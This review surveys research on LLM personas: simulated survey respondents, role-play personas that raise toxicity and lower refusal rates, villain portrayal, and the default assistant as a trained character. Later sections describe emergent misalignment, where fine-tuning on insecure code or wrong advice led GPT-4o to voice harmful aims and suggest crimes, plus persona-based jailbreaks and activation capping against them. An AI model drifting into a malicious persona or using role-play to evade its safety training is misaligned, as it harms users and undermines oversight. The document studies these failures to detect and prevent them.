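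Basing each agent on an interview gives the simulated answers a source of variety other than chance. Two nurses of the same age and income get the same demographic profile, so only chance can make their simulated answers differ. If one of them mentions in her interview that she lost her savings when a bank failed, her agent has a reason to distrust banks that the other nurse's agent lacks. An interview also covers many subjects at once, which should help keep each agent's answers connected.

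Zhao and colleagues point out that the method needs extensive data on every individual. Researchers who can interview a thousand people could ask them the survey questions directly. The agents are worth building if researchers want to ask them many more questions later and the interviews contain relevant information. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) explores an option that needs less data for attitudes to retirement, comparing agents given only demographic details with agents anchored in survey answers.

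Adding invented details to a demographic persona gives the model no information about any real person, and it doesn't seem to make the simulation more accurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, compared bare demographic profiles with three kinds of longer persona written by a model. One of their examples is Marcus, a warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's football team. They ran 30 tests based on 15 published studies of people and scored how well the simulated results matched the human ones, from 0 to 100. Average scores for the four kinds of persona were almost identical, between 58.7 and 59.5.

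Some of the longer personas reduced the spread of answers. In one test, 759 simulated people answered on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, 461 gave the top answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With personas written for that questionnaire, 754 gave the top answer, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment.

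The 12 models averaged between 50 and 64, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 came last, ten points behind its smaller version, GPT-4.1-Mini. Yuxuan Li and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may reason too well to imitate people who click "accept" without reading. Scores on tests of relations between answers tended to be either very high or very low, with a median of 76 and a mean of 59. These models date from 2025, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from the newer GPT 5.4 also diverged meaningfully from human ones, whether generated by a fast or a slow method.

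### Choices a paper should report

A silicon sample also depends on decisions unrelated to the people it represents. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the model uses the answer scale. With three options for each, a researcher could produce 81 different samples of the same population. A researcher who tries several and publishes the one that looks most plausible may mostly be confirming their own expectations.

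Readers can't judge this unless papers record the choices. Cheng and colleagues ask researchers to state the context, model, persona and topic of every simulation. They also ask researchers to state their own background and motives, because people tend to rely on stereotypes when they describe groups they don't belong to. But many of the expert-persona studies that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed didn't even name the model version. For a simulated survey, readers would also need to know which population the personas represent, where the profiles came from and which human data the researchers used as a check.

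### Pilot studies and average effects

Many of the method's defenders want it to supplement human participants, not replace them. Argyle and colleagues propose using silicon samples to test question wording and choose which relationships to study before collecting human data. One of their three studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3. If a simulated pilot misleads researchers, the human study that follows will usually expose the mistake, but it can't recover a good question that the pilot led them to drop. Angelina Wang and colleagues, who oppose replacing participants, accept that pilot studies may be a reasonable use.

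Estimating an average also asks less of a model than predicting individuals, because individual errors can cancel out across a group, as Huang and colleagues note. They cancel only if they point in different directions. The error in a simulated average is roughly

*b* + *s*/√*n*

where *b* is the bias that all the simulated people share, *s* is the size of their random errors and *n* is their number. With 10,000 personas, the usual margin of error for a yes-or-no question is about one percentage point, but it takes no account of *b*. A large silicon sample can therefore give a very precise wrong answer.

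Comparisons are even easier, because a model that overstates people's interest in every toothpaste by the same amount can still rank the toothpastes correctly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model answers in its own words and a program converts the reply into a rating. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced how people ranked the products by intention to buy, at about 90% of the reliability people show when asked twice. This is strong evidence for a narrow use, though it comes from companies with an interest in the result.

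In an experiment, a bias that affects both conditions equally disappears when a researcher subtracts one average from the other. Yuxuan Li and colleagues' 11 behavioural tests show that models' biases don't always affect both conditions equally. In one of the original studies, people disclosed more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. One set-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed this effect, because the agents treated the casual site as untrustworthy.

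Simulations using demographic profiles averaged 56 on the behavioural tests, only six points above what a simulation would score if the change of conditions had no effect. The formula also gives larger effects higher scores without comparing them with the size of the effect in people, so an exaggerated result can score higher than an accurate one. Researchers who want to predict average effects should first check the model against completed experiments on the same subject.

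Such checks are hardest when the questions could harm participants, because if it is too dangerous to ask real people, nobody can find out whether the simulated answers are right. Angelina Wang and colleagues allow that simulation may be justified when taking part would expose people to distressing material, and Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reports proposals to use it in research on suicide. A researcher quoted there calls this "incredibly risky", because answers that don't reflect how vulnerable people think could misdirect their treatment.

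## Harmful speech from assigned characters

A faithful portrayal of a cruel character has to include some cruelty. Nuo Chen and colleagues observed that a model plays enemies less convincingly as it becomes more helpful. *ERABAL* (2024), which presents a way of training role-playing agents, describes the conflict developers face. Dialogue involving villains tends to be biased or mean-spirited, but a cast with no villains is monotonous.

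### What a villain might do

Suppose a story about Ines Carrow needs a villain, and the model plays Mr Pell, a land agent who wants her cottage for the railway. He could do harm in several ways:

- He lies to Ines and threatens to have her mule shot. This depicts harm, as novels do, and the victim is fictional.
- He insults the person typing, or sneers at Irish labourers. This can hurt people outside the story, even if Pell would have said it.
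- He explains in working detail how to forge a deed. The instructions are as useful to the user as they are to Pell.

Playing Pell faithfully requires some kinds of harmful speech much more than others. The character depends on his lies and threats. The views behind his sneer are a harder case, because a land agent in 1911 might well have held them, and a novelist might include them for that reason. The forgery lesson adds almost nothing, since a scene only has to establish that Pell can forge a deed. A developer can therefore forbid dangerous help with little effect on the character, but a ban on everything unpleasant would make him impossible to play. Much of the research uses a single score for "toxicity" or "safety", which makes it hard to tell which of these harms a model has done.

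### ChatGPT in March 2023

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the study that all three 2024 surveys cite, measured offensive language. It assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 through the system prompt. Of these, 69 were historical figures, including 15 dictators, 12 journalists and 6 sportspeople. Another 12 were common names from six countries, and 9 were bare descriptions such as "a bad person". The model then had to either say something about a subject, such as a country, religion, race or profession, or finish a phrase from a collection in which many were already offensive.

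This produced more than 500,000 replies. Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated how often the model complied with requests for toxic remarks.

| Persona | Toxicity of remarks about a subject | Went along with toxic requests | Toxicity when finishing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
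| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure is a sixfold increase in toxicity, which matches the gap between "a terrible person" and no persona. It describes a demanding test. For the main analysis, the researchers asked the model to say something bad about each subject, and they recorded the most toxic of five replies. A "terrible person" who obliges is following both instructions, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have met abuse. When the model only had to finish a phrase, dictators scored 0.16. That is still above the 0.09 for no persona, but far below 0.40. (The researchers scored only one reply per phrase, which also lowers the figures in that column.)

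Other results are harder to explain as faithful role-play. When assigned the persona of Steve Jobs, the model called the European Union a "bureaucratic nightmare" run by people enriching themselves. Deshpande and colleagues point out that such invented opinions could defame the real person. They also found that the model was about three times as toxic toward some groups, including certain races, as toward others, whichever persona it was assigned. If the prejudice had come only from the characters, its targets should have changed with the character, so some of it must have come from the model.

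OpenAI has replaced that version of GPT-3.5 many times, so these numbers are out of date. There is some evidence that the general effect persists in later models. In *Persistent Personas?*, models from 2025 complied with more harmful requests at the start of a conversation when they were playing a character. But that study measured compliance, not insults, so it doesn't show whether the sixfold figure has changed. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) still relies on early studies for its claim that negative personas make models more toxic. It also notes that people have used role-play instructions to weaken models' refusals.

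### What training on a character does to refusals

Deshpande and colleagues changed only the prompt, while Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning in *Beware of Your Po!*. They trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on one character's dialogue from the RoleBench dataset, and gave each copy 520 harmful requests. In one example, the model used the playful manner of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify something harmful.

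Before training, the model refused 98.5% of harmful requests. The copies trained as characters refused 74.8% on average. Among ten characters examined more closely, Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% and Gaston refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94%, respectively.

Refusal rates clearly fell most in the copies trained to play villains, but the copy trained to play Hawking also refused less than the original model. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the character. Their main results don't include a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary dialogue, which would show how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning alone. A lower refusal rate also doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help every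 time it didn't refuse. A model playing Freddy Krueger, for example, could answer a request for a dangerous recipe with only a gruesome joke.

The researchers' remedy, SaRFT, first looks for training examples that are likely to weaken safety. It compares the same model under three conditions: with no system prompt (ref), with a description of the character (role), and with the description plus instructions to be unsafe (unsafe). For a message *x* and the character's reply *y*, it calculates

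*s*_role = log [π_role(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

*s*_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the reply. SaRFT flags the example if *s*_unsafe is larger. Both formulas have the same denominator, so the test comes down to whether the unsafe instructions make the reply more likely than the character description does alone. It flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's lines and 20% of Hawking's.

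SaRFT keeps the flagged lines in the training data. The model learns from all the dialogue, but on the flagged examples it also pays a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions:

*L* = *L*_role-play + λ*L*_penalty

A larger λ puts more weight on safety. Across ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning reduced Llama's refusal rate from 95.1% to 73.0%, while SaRFT kept it at 87.1%. SaRFT also worked on Qwen and Gemma models, though the tests included no model above 9 billion parameters.

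When the researchers applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples instead of the flagged ones, the refusal rate was still 82.9%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its old behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were used.

### The trade-off, and a figure of 62%

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, set out to measure the conflict between safety and good role-play directly. They gave nine models a safety test and a role-play test and reported a significant trade-off in all of them. Their method could hardly have found anything else. From a model's normalised safety score *S* and role-play score *U*, they calculated

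*P*_S = e^*S* / (e^*S* + e^*U*) and *P*_U = e^*U* / (e^*S* + e^*U*)

These two shares add up to 1, so when one rises, the other falls. A model that was excellent at both would get the same shares as one that was equally bad at both.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers identified 21 villains among RoleBench's 95 characters, including Hannibal Lecter and HAL 9000, and trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of dialogue in which the villains' share ranged from none to half. Each mixture contained about 25,000 exchanges. As the villains' share rose, the model scored worse on avoiding bias and offensiveness but better on knowing its characters and matching their style. This looks like a trade-off, but the safety test is multiple-choice, so it measures whether the model can recognise an offensive remark, which is only indirectly related to what its villains say.

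*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), a paper about agreeable characters that flatter the user, cites Tang and colleagues for the finding that villainous personas increase harmful outputs by 62%. That figure isn't in the text or tables of the paper that Tang and colleagues released in February 2025. Their chart of the villain experiment shows normalised scores on multiple-choice tests, so a 62% change there wouldn't mean a 62% increase in harmful outputs. Deshpande and colleagues did report a toxicity score of 0.62 for "a bad person", but nothing shows that the two numbers are connected. Unless a later version of Tang and colleagues' paper contains the figure, it shouldn't be cited as a finding.

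### Villains who are too nice

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that models are rather bad at playing villains, although the studies above could give the impression that they do it easily. The team took characters and scenes from CoSER, the collection based on novels, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the characters into four moral levels, with 200 characters per level in the test. The levels range from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king from *Game of Thrones*.

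Each of 18 models read a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A model judge then listed every lapse from the profile and gave it between 1 and 5 penalty points. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the penalties, *D*ₘ is the largest single penalty and *T* is the number of turns in which the character spoke. The last term compensates for the greater chance of a mistake in a longer performance.

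Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had more trouble with the shift to selfishness than with the further shift to malice. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help.

In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to get into a paranoid king's tower, which she does by seduction in the original novel. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls the king a fool and he shoves her. GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains, wrote her with "calculated smiles" and had the two probe each other for weaknesses.

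Yi and colleagues attribute models' weak portrayals of villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing the same model before and after such training, and some of their results don't fit it very well. Among the villains, the trait "loyal" drew heavier penalties (3.74) than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33), though safety training doesn't obviously discourage loyalty. They also say that the most safety-trained models do disproportionately badly as villains, citing the Claude family. But they don't measure how much safety training each model had, and the two lowest villain scores belong to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.45 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.48 between flawed but good characters and egoists, only slightly more than the average of 0.43.

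Schemers may simply be difficult to write. A manipulator has to want one thing while appearing to want another, and keep that up for a whole scene. The judge may also find such a character harder to follow. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may play characters better.

### Why both findings can be true

It may seem odd that personas make models more harmful and that models make poor villains. The studies tested different models on different things.

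| Study | What the researchers did | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Put a persona in GPT-3.5's prompt | Offensive language | More with hostile personas |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained small models on one character each | Refusals of harmful requests | Fewer, especially for villains |
| Tang and colleagues | Trained a small model on more villains | Multiple-choice tests of safety and role-play | Less safe, better at role-play |
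| Yi and colleagues | Put villains in the prompts of large, mostly commercial models | Match with the character's profile | Worse for villains than for heroes |

Yi and colleagues tested models as their developers had released them, so their results don't cover fine-tuning on a character, which can weaken safety training. Their scenes also didn't ask the characters for dangerous information, so a model's failure to play a villain well doesn't show whether it would have refused such a request.

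The same model could easily fail both at portraying a character and at withholding harmful instructions, because these are separate skills. Playing Mr Pell, it might shout at Ines, the widow he is supposed to charm, and then teach the user forgery methods that work.

Abusive language also does not make a villain convincing. The shouting match between Maeve and the king was less faithful than the version with calculated smiles, though it would probably get a higher toxicity score. In a scene like that, better acting would make the language less offensive. A convincing manipulator raises a different worry, because he is harmless only if he manipulates other characters and not the user.

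### What each remedy costs

Developers can act before, during or after training, and the table gives one example of each. The two role-play scores come from different tests, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Approach | Example | Effect on safety | Effect on the portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose safer characters | The selection rules in *ERABAL* | Leaves out characters with moral or legal risks | A narrower cast |
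| Add a kind persona to the prompt | "A good person" in Deshpande and colleagues | Toxicity of 0.06 against 0.11, or no change when finishing phrases | Replaces the character |
| Steer the model's word choice as it writes | ROSE, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Refusals back up from 73.0% to 94.5% | Loses 58% of what role-play training had gained |
| Protect safety during training | SaRFT | Refusals of 87.1% instead of 73.0% | No loss on a word-overlap score |
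| Adjust to the context | The method of Tang and colleagues, on a Mistral model | Safety score up from 0.645 to 0.722 | Role-play score down from 0.673 to 0.644 |

SaRFT appears to offer the best trade-off between safety and fidelity to the character, but its fidelity score is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and hardly changes when a "not" is missing. The score could miss a Freddy Krueger who has become slightly kinder. Nobody can say that SaRFT preserves villains until people who know the characters, or at least a good model judge, have compared the portrayals.

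Reinforcement learning could reward safety alongside other qualities, but MOA, the method by Liao and colleagues, does not. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* uses role-play itself as the defence by training a safety-minded role into the model's parameters. This approach suits an assistant better than it suits a character such as Mr Pell.

The simplest option is a filter, a separate program that reads the finished reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. Tang and colleagues say that aggressive filtering badly damages creative writing and role-play, but the paper they cite is, judging by its title, about personalised models, so this claim needs checking too. The danger is still easy to see, because a filter that reacts to hostile language would stop Pell from threatening the mule and might pass a calm, polite explanation of forgery.

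Tang and colleagues' method tries to avoid such bluntness by adapting to the situation. Before each reply, the model writes one target score for role-play and another for safety, then answers accordingly. A further round of training uses safer replies to messages that resemble risky exchanges with the villain being played. A model playing the Joker can then talk freely about his love of chaos but becomes careful when a user's question invites something worse.

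On Llama 3 8B, the full method improved both safety and role-play compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the further round of training cut the role-play score from 0.711 to 0.644, a larger loss than the researchers' description of "minimal" suggests. Three graduate students compared conversations with five villains and found the method safer than the alternatives and about as good at role-play.

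In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user asks the Joker whether he ever draws the line. The ordinary fine-tuned version replies, "Lines? What are those?" In the safer version, he says he won't hurt children or target the innocent. They present this as staying in character, but many Batman readers would disagree. The original reply was also harmless, since a fictional criminal's boast that he has no limits doesn't help anyone do harm. The model that scored replies for safety during training received only the user's message and the reply, so its scores couldn't account for the fact that the Joker was speaking.

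A more precise rule would be to check whether a reply could do harm outside the story. This would allow the Joker's boast but not instructions from him for building a bomb. It wouldn't settle whether to allow Pell's sneer at Irish labourers, because that depends on the audience. The sneer may be necessary for a history class studying 1911, but it isn't needed in a children's game.

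## The default assistant as a persona

Most of the experiments described so far compare a model playing a persona with the same model playing none. The surveys likewise treat a persona as an addition to a neutral system when they sort personas into kinds and explain how developers give them to a model.

On a rival view, the polite and helpful speaker who answers when nobody assigns a persona is also a character that developers have trained the model to play, rather than a neutral system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it a "privileged persona" because training makes it the usual character without removing the others. The instruction "You are Gaston" would then replace or modify an existing character, and the default character could also turn harmful without any such instruction.

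### The argument in four steps

The fullest statement of this view comes from three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim that the idea is new. Shanahan and colleagues had already described base models as role-playing, but called the effect of fine-tuning unclear. The Anthropic researchers argue that further training leaves the basic picture intact. A copy of their essay on a discussion forum, *the persona selection model*, sets out the argument formally:

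1. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text and so learns to simulate many characters. It also acquires several guesses about what an AI assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training, the later stage that produces a chatbot, changes the probability of each guess. Every training example counts as evidence about what sort of character would reply like that.
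3. The result is still a range of possible assistants, and each conversation narrows it further.
4. The assistant's character largely determines how the product behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what that character would do.

The second step works like Bayes' rule. For a character *c* and a training example with request *x* and reply *y*,

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) P(*c*)

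In an example with invented numbers, a model initially assigns a probability of 98% to the assistant being conscientious and 2% to it being malicious. A conscientious assistant leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one training example with such a hole, the two are about equally probable. After a second, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 98%.

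This would explain why GPT-4o, after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it to write insecure code in 2025, expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The theory also explains why the effect disappears when the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it on request is not evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

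One reader on the forum objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so training on it might have produced a well-meaning but careless assistant. Arithmetic supports this objection. If the careless programmer starts with a probability of 8% and leaves holes as often as the malicious one, the careless character stays four times as probable however much insecure code is added to the training data. The prediction therefore depends on each character's starting probability and how often each leaves holes, which nobody has measured.

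One of the essay's writers replied that the holes in the training examples looked deliberate, and pointed to a cleaner case. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for instance that the United States had 38 states. The opposite result would have been hard to explain with the theory. The reader's advice to test surprising predictions made in advance still seems right, especially as the theory allows for so many exceptions, including new skills, lapses out of character and clumsy performances. A single odd reply can therefore hardly refute it.

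### Who or what has the goals?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the assistant's character explains. They compare several possibilities, which differ mainly in whether anything besides the assistant has goals.

| View | Where goals come from | Is it enough to understand the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the model runs the simulation | Yes |
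| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
| Actor | A second human-like character who plays the assistant | Only if the actor is faithful |
| Narrative | The plot of a story in which the assistant appears | Not always |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The model itself, with the assistant as a mask | No |

On the router view, a system could deceive people without any character lying. If developers trained a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who knows about them and lies. It could also switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who answers honestly.

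Two observations count against the extreme views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model might. A model with strong goals of its own would presumably show them outside the chat format too. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not behave like a pure simulator when researchers had it continue a *user's* message about a coin toss, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Some of the assistant's preferences had spread to the user's text.

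The researchers think these observations do little to decide between the views. They are also unsure whether the theory will stay as useful as developers expand post-training, which could teach a model goals that belong to no character. They did not find the theory less useful during 2025, though, when post-training grew substantially. Another forum reader argues that heavy reinforcement learning will make it misleading to distinguish the assistant from the model at all.

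### Finding the assistant inside a model

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions in which it moves when the model's character changes. *The Assistant Axis* does this for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and demon. Five system prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. A model judge picked out the answers that were properly in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

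*v* = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

To place an answer on the axis, they average its activations into one list *h* and compute the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant persona, and a low value means it has moved towards the other roles. Plotting the value for every reply in a conversation shows when the model moves away from the assistant persona.

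In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. They found a similar axis in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The default assistant lay almost at the extreme of the evaluator end. When the researchers pushed base models' activations towards the assistant end and had the models complete "My job is to", they more often described helpful professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the first step of the Anthropic argument, since the material for the assistant was there before chatbot training.

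Pushing activations in this way is called activation steering. At a chosen layer, a program adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Steering tests causation as well as correlation. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen model named the laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the assistant persona, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

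### Which conversations move the assistant

The researchers studied drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Qwen, Gemma and Llama all stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

The researchers then grouped 15,000 of the users' messages by meaning. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the assistant in place. Four kinds of message moved it:

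- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- asking it to describe what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the model's next reply fairly well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one (0.10). "Drift" may therefore be slightly misleading. The model seems mostly to respond to what the user has just said, so its position shifts as the conversation becomes more intense. In one case, a series of practical questions brought a model playing a corrupt information broker back to the assistant's usual range.

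Moving away from the assistant made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. The researchers gave Qwen a role, asked it a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis can show that a model has left its usual character but not what sort of character has replaced it.

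### Setting a lower limit

The remedy in *The Assistant Axis*, activation capping, interferes only when an activation falls below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they collected, which was close to the assistant's average, and applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

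The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers. It cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful replies to about a quarter to a third of them. The researchers chose the threshold and layers after comparing many settings, apparently on the same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

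None of the four ability tests measured role-play. Capping keeps a model close to its assistant persona, so it would probably spoil some of the characters that users want. With capping, the model could still play the information broker, but it refused or suggested ethical alternatives, which is good behaviour for an assistant but unhelpful to someone writing a crime novel.

A cap can also fail outside the language it was designed for. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt Qwen's axis in 31 languages. Its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English versions had a similarity of 0.969. The ordinary assistant fell below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, so an English cap would alter its normal answers in them. It tended to fall further below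 in languages with less text on the web. No human had checked the machine-translated prompts, which may account for some of the differences.

### Character, style or symptom

The axis may partly measure style. Bards and ghosts differ from consultants in how they talk as well as in who they are, and confessions differ from checklists in style as well as content. Yoo and colleagues looked for the words most closely associated with each end and found nouns such as "recommendations" at the assistant end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other. A direction that separates plain advice from literary prose would produce much of the same pattern. Style alone would not easily explain why capping reduces harmful content, but one direction could combine style and persona.

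Movement along the axis can also be a symptom with no causal role. *Social Priors* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on different descriptions of the people who use AI, to test how this affected trust and cooperation. All the fine-tuned versions moved away from the assistant along the axis. Capping this movement left the trained attitudes essentially unchanged, so a developer could have used the axis to detect that the models had changed, but not to correct their attitudes.

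*The Assistant Axis* covers three open models of moderate size, all used without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that none was a leading model even at the time, and they doubt that a single linear direction can capture everything about the assistant.

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to study a character as many features instead of one direction. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used one on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, as it answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. After filtering, the assistant shared 44 features with the personas at the middle layer but only 7 with the story characters.

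This evidence suggests that a model given a persona, such as the janitor, keeps part of the assistant and builds the persona on top of it. This could help explain why characters such as Gaston revert to the assistant in long conversations, rather than to some other character. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but larger models may be organised differently.

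### How bad advice brings out a villain

The same methods can show how training changes a character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a team at Anthropic used descriptions of traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up to find a direction for each. Marks and colleagues report that steering along one of these directions produces the trait, and that both prompts and training data can move a model along it. The direction for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to examples of such content in ordinary text. *The Assistant Axis* reports that the team also showed that such directions can detect changes caused by fine-tuning, and proposed a form of steering during training to prevent unwanted changes.

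Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated emergent misalignment in more detail in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers, each set covering one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Some sets contained correct answers, some obviously wrong ones and some subtly wrong ones. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

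Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, even though a reward is only a number and contains no examples of bad behaviour to copy. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

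To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

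The researchers selected these ten features for their effect on behaviour, so that effect is little evidence that the features represent characters. The text that activates them is better evidence. In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several of the others activate on sarcasm. The selection did not require these patterns, which suggests that bad advice about cars had made an existing type of character more active.

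In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this explanation by identifying the relevant part of the model before any bad training, which is stronger evidence of a cause than describing a model that has already changed. It also tries to separate persona from style, which it says earlier work on activations had found entangled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the explanation, proposing instead that harmful training damages a model's ability to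 keep its characters apart. To decide between the accounts, it suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving how its other personas answer questionnaires, then checking whether the assistant still turns harmful.

### What this changes about risk

All three 2024 surveys warn that assigning a persona can make a model toxic. Research on the default assistant describes two ways harm can also arise without an assigned persona. An intense conversation can move the assistant away from its usual character, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change that character across all conversations. A company that offers no role-play would still need to test for both.

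The second danger can be hard to detect from a model's behaviour. When Miles Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct training data, misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, when the usual test still showed no misalignment. Monitoring a model's internal features might therefore give an early warning, although the researchers already knew which misbehaviour to look for. Training on just 120 examples of secure code then reduced the misalignment to 0.1%, but the researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may not respond so well.

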